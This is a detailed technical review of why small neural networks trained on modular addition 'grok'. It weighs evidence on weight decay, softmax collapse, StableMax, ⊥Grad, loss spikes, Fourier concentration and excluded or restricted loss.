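Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 and similar tasks, with cross-entropy loss and usually without weight decay. A network that already fits its examples can still lower this loss by scaling up its logits, which doesn't change any of its answers. In a homogeneous network, the gradient therefore comes to point along the weights. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In the output layers of their networks, the cosine between the weight update and the direction of the weights rose as high as 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions.

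The growing logits eventually cause a rounding error. For one training example, let r be the sum of the exponentials of the wrong logits, divided by the exponential of the right one. The loss is log(1 + r), and the gradient on the right answer's logit is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}-1=-\frac{r}{1+r}$$

Standard software computes the left-hand side. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1, so for smaller r both the loss and this gradient are computed as exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients on the wrong answers' logits remain nonzero, but there is no longer any gradient to raise the right answer's logit. Using 64-bit arithmetic only delays the problem until r falls to about 10⁻¹⁶.

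To test whether collapse stops generalisation, Prieto and colleagues tracked the share of collapsed examples in a network with two hidden layers. When they trained on larger shares of the addition table without weight decay, test accuracy rose until collapse set in. The rise stopped earlier in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, so the network looked like one that cannot generalise without decay. They also removed the gradients from the right answers in a network that was partway through generalising, from epoch 6,000 on. Its progress stopped, much as in the collapsed runs.

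It is less clear that softmax collapse explains Nanda and colleagues' failed run. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) lists them among researchers who used 64-bit arithmetic to limit such errors. Training can also stall earlier because of ε, the small constant in AdamW's divisor, as Prieto and colleagues observed in some of their runs. With ε at 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient stays at 10⁻¹² moves by only 0.004 over 40,000 steps. Training in the failed run may therefore have almost stopped before the rotation circuit could form. If so, the run's flat excluded loss does not show that the circuit needs weight decay to form.

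### Keeping training going without decay

If rounding errors are the obstacle, removing them should allow a network to generalise without decay. Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that changes more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0\end{cases}$$

They call the result StableMax. Suppose the right logit is 20 and a wrong one is −20. With exponentials, the wrong answer's term is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times the right one's, too small to change their sum even in 64-bit arithmetic. With StableMax it is 1/441 of the right one's. Networks trained with StableMax on 40% of the pairs generalised without weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially. The weights of the output layer also became concentrated in a few frequencies. Prieto and colleagues describe that observation as "very superficial", but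 it suggests that a network can develop this structure without a cleanup phase driven by decay.

StableMax changes the gradients as well as the rounding. They fade much more slowly as the logits grow, so the network may generalise because it receives a stronger training signal. Barron and colleagues tested the effect of rounding more directly by keeping ordinary cross-entropy and rewriting the computation so that r is not lost when added to 1. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, networks with the standard and the corrected computation both reached about 61% test accuracy by step 1,250. The standard version then hit the rounding limit and dropped to 23%, while the corrected one continued to 85%. Rounding errors alone can therefore stop a network that has begun to generalise and reverse its progress.

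With a decay setting of 0.2, the corrected version reached 100% on the same task. The two experiments used different values of ε, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that decay does more than protect against rounding. *When Data Falls Short* suggests the same. Even with StableMax, its networks failed to generalise within 15,000 iterations when they had 30% of the pairs and no decay, but succeeded with a decay setting of 1.

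Prieto and colleagues' other remedy acts on the growth of the logits itself. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights and keeps only the perpendicular part:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\perp L,\qquad \|\theta_{t+1}\|^2=\|\theta_t\|^2+\eta^2\,\|\nabla_\perp L\|^2$$

The second equation follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Under this rule, plain gradient descent can never reduce the norm. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 still reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without a period of only memorising. In a separate comparison on modular addition, ⊥Grad led to generalisation sooner than the best of several weight decay settings.

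This shows that a network can generalise without a falling norm. The size of the norm may still matter, because ⊥Grad also prevents most of the norm growth that would otherwise occur. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that networks held at a low enough norm generalise quickly, which is compatible with the ⊥Grad result.

From these experiments, Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and runaway logits. Early in training, a network lowers its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its weights, which also increases the weight penalty. Once further scaling no longer lowers the sum of the two, only changes in the direction of the weights can lower it, and these produce the general solution. On this account, decay allows learning to continue, and the delay is the time the weights spend growing before decay stops them. If decay did only this,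 the norm would only need to stop rising, but in the experiments of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* it fell a long way after memorisation.

### Sudden spikes in the loss

Thilak and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, described another way a network might generalise without weight decay. After memorising, networks trained with Adam can alternate between long periods of almost zero loss and sudden spikes, and test accuracy sometimes jumps at a spike. They suggested that these slingshots may act as a hidden regulariser, an influence on training that favours simpler solutions.

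Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to softmax collapse. When all the examples in a batch have collapsed, the gradients nearly vanish, and so does the optimiser's running average of their squares. Eventually weight decay, which shrinks the logits, or the remaining gradients on wrong answers move some examples back across the rounding limit. The gradients on their right answers then return abruptly. Adam divides these by the running average, which is still tiny, so the weights take a very large step. The spikes disappeared with the corrected computation.

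Spikes do not reliably help a network to generalise. If the network normalises its internal values just before the output layer and has no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits. Later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, much like with a lower learning rate, and this can help. But in Barron and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 31, which had no such normalisation and a weight decay setting of 1, average test accuracy was 94% with spikes and 100% without them. The fall from 61% to 23% on a² + b² also followed a spike. Nanda and colleagues concluded that slingshots are unnecessary for grokking.

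Barron and colleagues' analysis also qualifies the claim that weight decay prevents rounding errors. Under AdamW, a weight with gradient g stops moving when

$$\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}=-\lambda\theta$$

When g is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. Because g shrinks in proportion to r, they predict that r settles near ε, and in their experiments it did. The default ε is 10⁻⁸, which is slightly below the 32-bit rounding limit of 6 × 10⁻⁸. So with default settings, decay does not prevent softmax collapse in a 32-bit network, though it can help the network recover afterwards.

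The same equation partly resolves a difficulty for the first two views, which assume a penalty on squared weights. Plain gradient descent with a squared penalty of strength ελ would also settle where |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. So once the gradients are small compared with ε, AdamW settles as if it had such a penalty, though an extremely weak one (10⁻⁸ at a decay setting of 1).

### Learning from a network that already generalises

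*When Data Falls Short* presents its experiments as a refutation of the theories that link grokking to weight decay or a falling norm. A one-layer transformer, the teacher, was first trained on addition modulo 113 with 35% of the pairs. It was then used to train a second network, the student, on addition modulo 107 through knowledge distillation. The student's loss combined the usual penalty for wrong answers with a penalty for probabilities that differed from the teacher's. Each input consisted of a, b, the operator sign and P. The network gives its answer at P, but the student was trained to match the teacher's output at the operator sign. This was meant to transfer something general about addition rather than the answers for one modulus.

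Trained on 20% of the pairs (about 2,290 examples), students without a teacher failed to generalise within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. Students with a teacher generalised quickly even without decay, and their weight norm rose throughout. The pattern was the same for subtraction. Decay still improved the students' final accuracy.

However, the teacher helps the student a great deal. It has already found a general solution to a closely related problem. For 5,778 of the 11,449 possible pairs, a + b is less than 107, so the answer is the same under both moduli. Imitation also limits the growth of the logits, because a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can't reduce that part of the loss by scaling its logits up. *When Data Falls Short* lists regularisation among the benefits of distillation. The experiment therefore shows that other information and another regulariser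 can replace weight decay, but it is weak evidence that a network could find the rule unaided from so few examples.

### Why a rising norm is compatible with the first view

*When Data Falls Short* also argues that the rising norm disproves Varma and colleagues' theory that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. But efficiency is the size of the logits relative to the norm, so it can improve while the norm rises. In a homogeneous network of degree 2, suppose the squared norm is 50 and the margin is 10. If training raises them to 200 and 100, the margin per unit of squared norm rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Scaled back to a margin of 10, the new solution would have a squared norm of only 20.

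There is reason to expect this improvement even without weight decay. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that, under cross-entropy, training continues to increase the margin relative to the norm after the network has fitted every example. Prieto and colleagues point out that rounding errors can stop this process too early. A preference for efficient solutions may therefore exist without weight decay but act too slowly, or stop too soon, to be visible in an ordinary experiment.

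### Squared loss and image recognition

Squared loss removes much of the incentive to scale up the outputs, since outputs larger than their targets increase the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, could produce grokking in shallow networks without regularisation. In Kumar and colleagues' account, a network first fits its examples with features that hardly change (lazy training) and generalises later, when its features change substantially (rich training). This resembles the third view, but weight decay is not needed to maintain the error that changes the features, because the error left when a network first classifies every training example correctly can keep changing them.

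Multiplying the network's outputs by a constant changes the length of the delay, because a network with a large multiplier can fit its examples with smaller changes to its weights. Prieto and colleagues confirmed this for a shallow network with squared loss. In deeper networks, and in networks trained on cross-entropy without regularisation, no multiplier they tried led to generalisation. The change from lazy to rich training therefore explains some cases of grokking without decay, but it doesn't show how to produce grokking without decay in the networks where decay seems to matter most.

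Networks trained on handwritten digits can also generalise without a falling weight norm. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a network on 1,000 images from the MNIST collection, starting from weights eight times their usual size. With ordinary training, the norm fell as the network generalised. Golechha then subtracted a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss (δ‖θ‖², with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) to reward larger weights. The network still generalised late, while its norm was rising.

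This experiment is often harder to interpret than it looks, because the listed settings include a weight decay of 0.01. The reversed penalty appears far too small to overcome it, but AdamW rescales the penalty along with the rest of the loss gradient. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, once the other gradients are negligible, the penalty enlarges each weight by 0.04 times the learning rate per step, while decay shrinks it by 0.01 times the learning rate. The net effect is growth, as Golechha observed. A falling total norm was therefore unnecessary in this network, although decay was still part of its training. (Golechha also chose δ by manual search, so the result shows only that such a case exists.)

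Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, test more clearly whether decay is needed. They trained a similar network, also on 1,000 digit images, but with zero weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked near one million, while the weight norm increased. Much later, test accuracy collapsed. The network used squared loss, so softmax collapse could not have affected it. The result may not carry over to modular addition, because the network, like Golechha's, started from unusually large weights, and because recognising digits is not the same as learning an exact rule.

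### Necessity, speed and erasure

These experiments refute the claim that a network needs weight decay or a falling norm to generalise. Several replace decay with something else that limits memorisation or the growth of the logits, such as ⊥Grad or distillation. Prieto and colleagues also got networks to generalise by penalising the size of the logits, and Nanda and colleagues did so with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. But the runs with StableMax, with Barron and colleagues' corrected loss and with squared loss had no explicit regulariser.

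The evidence still supports the claim that decay speeds up generalisation. Stronger decay usually shortens the delay, as long as networks can still fit their examples. Prieto and colleagues found the same when they compared decay settings, except that a setting of 8 prevented full generalisation. ⊥Grad was even faster, but this shows only that decay is not the quickest method. The delay also depends on how easily a network can memorise. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a list with a single 1, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation.

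A network that generalises without decay cannot show whether decay, when present, erases memorisation in a network such as Nanda and colleagues'. Even in the runs without decay, we cannot tell from the total norm what happened to the memorising weights. If the two solutions use separate weights, the squared norm of the memorising part could fall from 40 to 4 while that of the general part rises from 10 to 96, doubling the total from 50 to 100.

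The memorising part could also stay the same size while the general solution grows to outweigh it. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, memorisation raises a wrong answer's logit by 5 and the general solution raises the right answer's by 2, so the network answers wrongly. If the general solution's contribution grows to 16, the network answers correctly, although it has erased nothing. Weight decay makes this growth harder to sustain, so networks trained with and without decay may reach the right answer in different ways.

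## Are memorising solutions spread out, and why would a squared penalty care?

A common explanation of cleanup is that memorising weights are spread over many frequencies and the general solution over a few, so weight decay wears away memorisation and spares the rule. But a sum of squares does not depend on how a vector is spread over frequencies. Write a vector v of 113 numbers as a sum of a constant, cosines and sines, each scaled to length 1, with coefficients cⱼ. Then

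$$\sum_{x} v_x^2=\sum_{j} c_j^2$$

The same holds in every orthonormal basis (a set of perpendicular directions of length 1), because turning the axes does not change the length of a vector. For example, although a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere contains all 56 frequencies and a cosine scaled to length 1 contains only one, both have a squared norm of 1.

Other penalties do distinguish between these two vectors:

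| Vector of length 1 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single nonzero entry (56 frequencies) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine (one frequency) | 1 | 9.6 | 0.13 |

A penalty on absolute values favours the single entry, while a limit on the largest weight, which Xie and Li derived for AdamW under certain conditions, favours the cosine. The squared penalty is the same for both, so if it removes memorisation, the reason must lie in how the network combines its weights.

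### The penalty on splitting an output

Under the first view's cost rule, a path that multiplies D weights to produce an output z has a squared norm of at least Dz^(2/D). If n identical paths share one unit of output equally, their total cost relative to a single path is

$$\frac{n\,D\,(1/n)^{2/D}}{D}=n^{\,1-2/D}$$

For four paths, this is 0.25 with one factor, 1 with two factors and about 1.59 with three. With six factors, roughly the degree of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, it is 2.5. Splitting an output over several paths therefore lowers the squared penalty in a linear model, leaves it unchanged with two factors, and raises it with three or more.

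However, the calculation applies to frequencies only if each one takes a separate path through the network. One neuron's weights can contain all 56 frequencies without having a larger norm.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that this is approximately true early in the training of a two-layer network with small weights. Each neuron in this network has input weights u for the number a, input weights v for b, and output weights w. For each frequency r, the strengths of the three follow equations that involve no other frequency:

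$$\dot u_r\approx C\,w_r\bar v_r-\lambda u_r,\qquad \dot v_r\approx C\,w_r\bar u_r-\lambda v_r,\qquad \dot w_r\approx C\,u_r v_r-\lambda w_r$$

The strengths are complex numbers, which record the size and phase of a wave, and a bar reverses the sign of the phase. Each frequency in each neuron is therefore a path with three factors. If the phases match and all three strengths equal x, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x$$

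A frequency's strength grows only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.015, a strength that starts at 0.02 grows, while one that starts at 0.01 shrinks towards zero. Weight decay sets this threshold, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies exceed it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with 2,000 hidden neurons, training on 80% of the pairs and giving a tenth of the training examples random labels. The norms of most neurons shrank towards zero. The few neurons that grew were mostly concentrated on one frequency, and their growth came almost entirely from the correctly labelled examples. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label but got no unseen pair right. With weight decay of 0.0005, it generalised and stopped fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. These values apply to Adam with the penalty inside the loss;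 AdamW needed values about a thousand times larger. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training, so it explains the selection of frequencies better than it explains the later loss of memorisation.

Weight decay is not the only cause of this selection. In the same equation without decay, a frequency that starts slightly stronger still grows faster than the others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He and colleagues) proves that, in a similar network, the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-matched phases comes to dominate each neuron.

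### One wave serves every example

Memorisation also costs more because each stored answer helps with only one example, while a wave helps with all of them. A two-layer network whose neurons square their input makes it possible to compare the costs exactly. For answer c, each neuron contributes

$$(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$$

A neuron can store the fact that 100 + 50 gives 37 modulo 113 by responding only to a = 100 and b = 50, with strength 1 for each. The pair (100, 50) then produces 2² = 4, but every other pair with a = 100 or b = 50 produces 1. With 30% of the table in the training set, the neuron also pushes about 67 other training pairs towards 37, at a quarter of full strength. A second neuron with v and w reversed in sign cancels this interference exactly, but doubles the weight needed. A complete look-up table therefore needs two neurons per example.

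A wave in a + b − c needs six neurons per frequency, however many examples there are. The following costs are for a margin of 1 with P = 113, with each solution's weights balanced to minimise its cost:

| Solution | Neurons | Sum of squared weights | Sum of cubed neuron norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table for 3,830 pairs | 7,660 | 9,120 | 9,950 |
| One frequency | 6 | 36,600 | 2,860,000 |
| Five key frequencies | 30 | 1,360 | 9,160 |
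| All 56 frequencies | 336 | 1,860 | 4,370 |

The squared penalty for the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network is about a seventh of the penalty for the look-up table. Using one frequency incurs a very large penalty because the nearest wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. Using all 56 separates the answers best but divides the output among more neurons, so the total penalty is higher than with five.

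Even the solution that uses every frequency has a penalty only a fifth as large as the table's. Memorisation therefore has a large penalty in this network because it needs separate weights for each example, not because it contains many frequencies. The table has the smaller penalty when there are fewer than about 570 examples.

These figures are only a guide to real networks. A trained network may well find a way to memorise that incurs a smaller penalty than a plain look-up table, and the transformer can share its embedding and output matrices between stored answers. But the figures do give a reason for the rule to have a low penalty at a realistic number of examples, which the argument from dataset size did not.

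### What margin maximisation proves

The last column of the table uses the penalty from the main theorem of *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked which weights give the largest margin for a fixed norm. This is relevant to training because Wei and colleagues had already proved that, in a homogeneous network trained on cross-entropy, the weights that minimise loss plus penalty approach the largest possible margin for their norm as the penalty becomes very weak.

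Morwani and colleagues studied the squaring network above, trained on the complete addition table. They proved that if the network has at least 4(P − 1) neurons, then in every maximum-margin solution each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. To prove this, they found the neurons that add most to the average margin, then combined them so that all inputs reach the same margin. Weights that aren't concentrated in frequency can also fit the whole table, but with smaller margins.

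The theorem therefore supports concentration within each neuron but not across the network. The difference comes from the norm it uses. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its norm, and the penalty is the sum of the cubed norms, so dividing an output among similar neurons leaves the penalty unchanged. The network can then use all 56 frequencies to separate the answers as well as possible. Under an ordinary squared penalty, dividing an output increases the penalty, and the table shows that five frequencies can have a lower penalty than 56.

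*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers, where again each neuron uses one frequency and every frequency appears in the network. Neither theorem directly compares the rule with memorisation, because the network trains on every possible input and there are no unseen ones to test it on.

### How concentrated trained networks are

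Researchers use two main measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, is 0 if all frequencies have equal norm. If k of n frequencies share the norm equally and the rest have none, it is 1 − k/n, or 0.91 for five out of 56. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) introduced the inverse participation ratio (IPR) to this task:

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k |\hat w_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\hat w_k|^2\right)^2}$$

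Here ŵ is the Fourier transform of one neuron's weights. If n components have equal strength, the IPR is 1/n. A single wave has an IPR of 1/2 because the usual transform represents it as two equal components. For P = 113, a vector with a single nonzero entry has an IPR of 1/113.

Nanda and colleagues found strong concentration throughout their main network. The matrix that turns neurons into logits has a rank of about 10, and the part of it outside the ten directions for the key frequencies has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For each of 433 neurons (84.6%), a simple formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in its activity. When they deleted all components of the logits except those at the key frequencies, test loss fell by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so the deleted components were slightly harmful.

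Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, develop a similar structure. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 with a small amount of weight decay. The trained network used six frequencies, and three of its four weight matrices needed only 12 components to keep accuracy at 100%. Other networks, trained on up to 70% of the pairs, used six to eight.

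In the first of these networks, removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing several had a much larger effect:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

Two-layer networks without attention often use more frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on the complete table, used all 11 frequencies available for P = 23, although each neuron used only one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, in networks trained with some wrong labels, every frequency was dominant in at least one neuron, and that wider networks used the frequencies more evenly. A general solution therefore need not be limited to a few frequencies, though in all these networks individual neurons specialise.

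### Is memorisation spread out?

There is much less evidence that memorisation is spread out. Nanda and colleagues assume it is when they define excluded loss, writing that the memorising solution "should be spread out in the Fourier domain". If so, deleting five frequencies from the logits should badly damage the rule but have very little effect on memorisation.

This is correct for the pure look-up table from the first view, which gives the right answer a logit of 1 for 30% of the pairs. Deleting the five key frequencies lowers the right answers' logits on the training pairs only from 1 to about 0.97. But a network doesn't have to memorise this way.

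The main network memorised without the five frequencies it later used, but it could have relied on five others. Nanda and colleagues partly address this with another version of excluded loss, in which they delete each of the 56 frequencies separately and record the largest loss. They report broadly similar curves, which suggests that no single frequency was essential for memorisation. But a network can rely on a few frequencies without needing any single one. Rangamani's network depended on only six and kept almost all its accuracy when any one of them was removed.

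The Gini coefficients of the weights also stayed fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply in cleanup. Random starting weights are spread almost evenly over frequencies, so the memorising network's weights were probably still spread out. But some of that spread may have come from starting weights that had no effect on the answers, and the Gini coefficient cannot separate these from the weights used for memorisation.

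Other findings suggest that memorising networks already have some of the structure of addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes memorisation as a "perturbed" form of the process that selects frequencies, after which weight decay removes the remaining noise and refines the features. On this account, the weights that memorise partly overlap with those that later compute the rule.

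Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a simpler structure. They trained two-layer transformers on addition and on division. Before the networks generalised, accuracy on unseen division problems was near zero, but accuracy on unseen addition problems matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set. The networks had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. Merrill and colleagues therefore describe the network in this phase as "not exactly memorizing".

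Their main experiment counts the neurons a network uses before and after it generalises. The task was sparse parity, in which each input has 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, which the network must identify. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with weight decay. At intervals, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest input weights.

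The number of neurons the network needed fell by orders of magnitude just as it began to generalise. In five runs, the final sets contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. These neurons had been nearly inactive during memorisation and then grew rapidly, while those that had been most active during memorisation became less active. This is the clearest evidence that a compact solution replaces a widely distributed one, and it does not depend on assigning parts of the output to different circuits.

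The measure captures spread over neurons, though, not over frequencies, and it may exaggerate the change. Before the network generalises, its outputs on unseen inputs may be close to the boundary between the two answers, so removing even an unimportant neuron could change a prediction. The squared penalty alone also doesn't explain why so few neurons remained. Apart from biases, each path through the network multiplies two weights, so sharing an output among sixty copies of a neuron would incur the same penalty as using one.

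### Dropout, absolute values and compression

If a squared penalty is what makes the weights concentrated, networks that generalise without it might look different. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, all the networks that switched off each neuron with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 generalised. The following comparison includes six one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs:

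| Training | Gini of embedding | Gini of neuron-to-logit matrix | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 | 2–5 |
| Dropout, probability 0.5 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 5–7 |
| Dropout, probability 0.2 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 8–9 |

The dropout networks had far less concentrated embeddings, but they all answered at least 99% of unseen pairs correctly. Two of the three with a dropout probability of 0.5 reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than any network with weight decay. A network can therefore generalise very well without concentrated weights.

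The dropout networks still appear to compute addition mainly by rotation. Nanda and colleagues trained three networks at each setting. With a dropout probability of 0.5, waves at the key frequencies explained 86% to 89% of the variation in the networks' logits. One possible explanation is that, without decay, weights that contribute nothing to the answer remain. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that these networks may have needed more training, and that dropout encourages redundancy because any neuron may be switched off.

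They also tried a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and none of those networks generalised. They suggest that this penalty favours a small number of nonzero weights, which discourages waves. In the first table in this section, for example, the penalty is 9.6 times as large for a single cosine as for a single entry of the same length.

However, the penalties may have been too strong. Nanda and colleagues added the penalty to the loss at strengths of 1, 10 and 100. A network with all its weights at zero has a loss of 4.73. If the penalty was the plain sum of absolute values, then even at a strength of 1, a network whose absolute weights add up to more than 4.73 cannot have a lower total loss than the all-zero network. That sum is very small for a transformer with more than 200,000 weights. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether a weaker penalty of this kind would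 prevent generalisation.

Compression experiments also distinguish having small or few weights from having concentrated frequencies. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 70% of the pairs modulo 113 and varied only the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights led to grokking, and small ones led to steady learning, with little delay between fitting and generalising. The average IPR was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so both kinds of network had neurons with a clear dominant frequency. But networks that started with small weights could lose many more weights before their accuracy fell.

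When Manning-Coe and colleagues used ten times more weight decay and small starting weights, they could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The average IPR fell by almost a factor of ten. They interpret this as the frequency representation breaking down, which would mean that stronger decay made the network more compact but less concentrated in frequency. But the average counts every neuron equally, so many nearly dead neurons with no clear frequency could also have lowered it. The networks were also close to failure, since 30% more decay stopped them from learning.

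### A measurement that would settle the matter

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* defines a measure that might seem suited to separating memorisation from the rule. Its Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b:

$$A_H=\frac{\|P_{\text{add}}H\|^2}{\|C\,H\|^2}$$

H is the table of every neuron's activity on every pair, C subtracts each neuron's average, and P_add keeps only the part that depends on the sum. A neuron that responds to a single pair modulo 113 scores about 0.009. But a perfectly regular neuron that computes (cos wa + cos wb)² scores only 0.4, because its activity also contains waves in a, b and a − b. So a low score alone can't identify memorisation, and the measure does not show how many frequencies the memorising part uses.

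A better test would give random labels to a small share of the training examples, since the network can fit those labels only by memorising them. At several points in training, one could delete different sets of frequencies from the logits and measure accuracy on only those examples. The drop in accuracy should depend mainly on how many frequencies one deletes if memorisation is spread out, and heavily on which ones if it is concentrated.

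A second experiment could test whether it matters that splitting an output over many paths increases the squared penalty. It would compare the squaring network trained under that penalty with the same network trained under Morwani and colleagues' penalty on cubed neuron norms, which splitting does not increase. Based on the calculated penalties, the network with the cubed penalty should use more frequencies and still learn the rule rather than a look-up table. If memorisation disappeared just as completely under both penalties, the added penalty for splitting could not be what removes it.

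## Does removing memorisation cause the jump in test accuracy?

Removing memorisation may not cause the jump in test accuracy, even where weight decay does remove it. On the first view, the network already has a working rule when cleanup begins, but the memorising part masks its effect by pushing the outputs for unseen pairs towards wrong answers. On the third view, the rule is still forming while test accuracy rises.

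The suddenness of the jump fits both views. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the logit of one wrong answer exceeds that of the right answer by 10, giving a margin of −10 and a loss of about 10. If the margin then rises steadily, the loss falls to 5 at a margin of −5, 0.7 at 0, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. On a logarithmic scale, the loss stays nearly flat and then drops sharply. The curve is the same whether the margin rises because the rule grows or because memorisation shrinks.

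### What excluded and restricted loss can show

To separate the two, Nanda and colleagues split the logits into parts. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b:

$$\text{logits}=\text{constant}+K+R$$

K contains the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, and R contains everything else. Restricted loss is the loss when R is set to zero. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when K is set to zero.

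A low excluded loss means the network can fit its training examples without the key frequencies. If excluded loss later rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network now needs those frequencies to fit examples it used to fit without them. R alone no longer fits the examples, so memorisation has weakened. The rise does not show how R affects the answers on unseen pairs.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would perform using only the key frequencies. If it is low while test loss is high, the network has a usable rule but R is making its answers worse. The first view predicts this for the start of cleanup.

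However, like Varma and colleagues' way of separating the two circuits, this method can give evidence of a rule when there is only a look-up table. Suppose the table gives the right answer a logit of 20 on the 30% of pairs used in training, and all other logits are zero. Keeping only the five key frequencies leaves the right answer with a logit of about 0.53 on both seen and unseen pairs, and the strongest wrong answer with about 0.28. Accuracy would be close to 100%, but the loss would be about 4.2, not far below the 4.73 from guessing. A low restricted loss is therefore much better evidence of a rule than high accuracy with the same frequencies.

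### The main run, phase by phase

During memorisation, excluded loss falls together with training loss, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. In the next two phases, Nanda and colleagues found the following changes:

| Measure | Circuit formation (epochs 1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (epochs 9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Stays high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
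| Excluded loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

The rise in excluded loss is good evidence that the network starts to rely on the rule long before test loss drops, because a look-up table could not produce that rise. Nanda and colleagues also fitted the five cosines to the logits throughout training and found that each cosine grew smoothly. When they kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved before the full network's accuracy did. This result is weak evidence on its own, because a look-up table could produce the same accuracy. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise.

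The network starts removing memorisation while it is still building the general circuit. The squared weights fall throughout circuit formation, and are already shrinking thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps. Excluded loss has also stopped rising by the time cleanup starts, so R can no longer fit the training pairs by itself. Cleanup therefore seems to remove only what is left of the memorised answers, which still causes errors on unseen pairs.

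The rule keeps improving during cleanup. Restricted loss continues to fall, and its rate of decline changes just as test loss begins to drop. Some of this apparent improvement may come from removing memorisation, because the remains of memorisation can also contain the key frequencies and disturb K until those remains shrink. Even so, Nanda and colleagues go too far in describing the circuit as complete at the start of cleanup.

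The sharp rise in the Gini coefficients during cleanup could come from growth at the key frequencies or from shrinking at the others. Since the sum of squared weights is falling sharply, shrinking probably accounts for much of the change. However, the other frequencies do not disappear completely. In each of the four runs from other random starts, deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the final test loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

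### Generalising while the norm still grows

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He and colleagues describe a run in which most of the generalisation came before the weight norm began to fall. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on 75% of the input pairs for addition modulo 23, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 2.

This network adds the vectors for its two input numbers before the first layer, so it always gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a). When it had memorised the training pairs, at about step 2,200, test accuracy was already around 70%, but it answered correctly only the test pairs whose reversed pair was in the training set. A random split would, on average, leave about 37 of the 132 test pairs without their reversed pair in the training set, so the delayed generalisation in this run concerns only a few dozen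 pairs.

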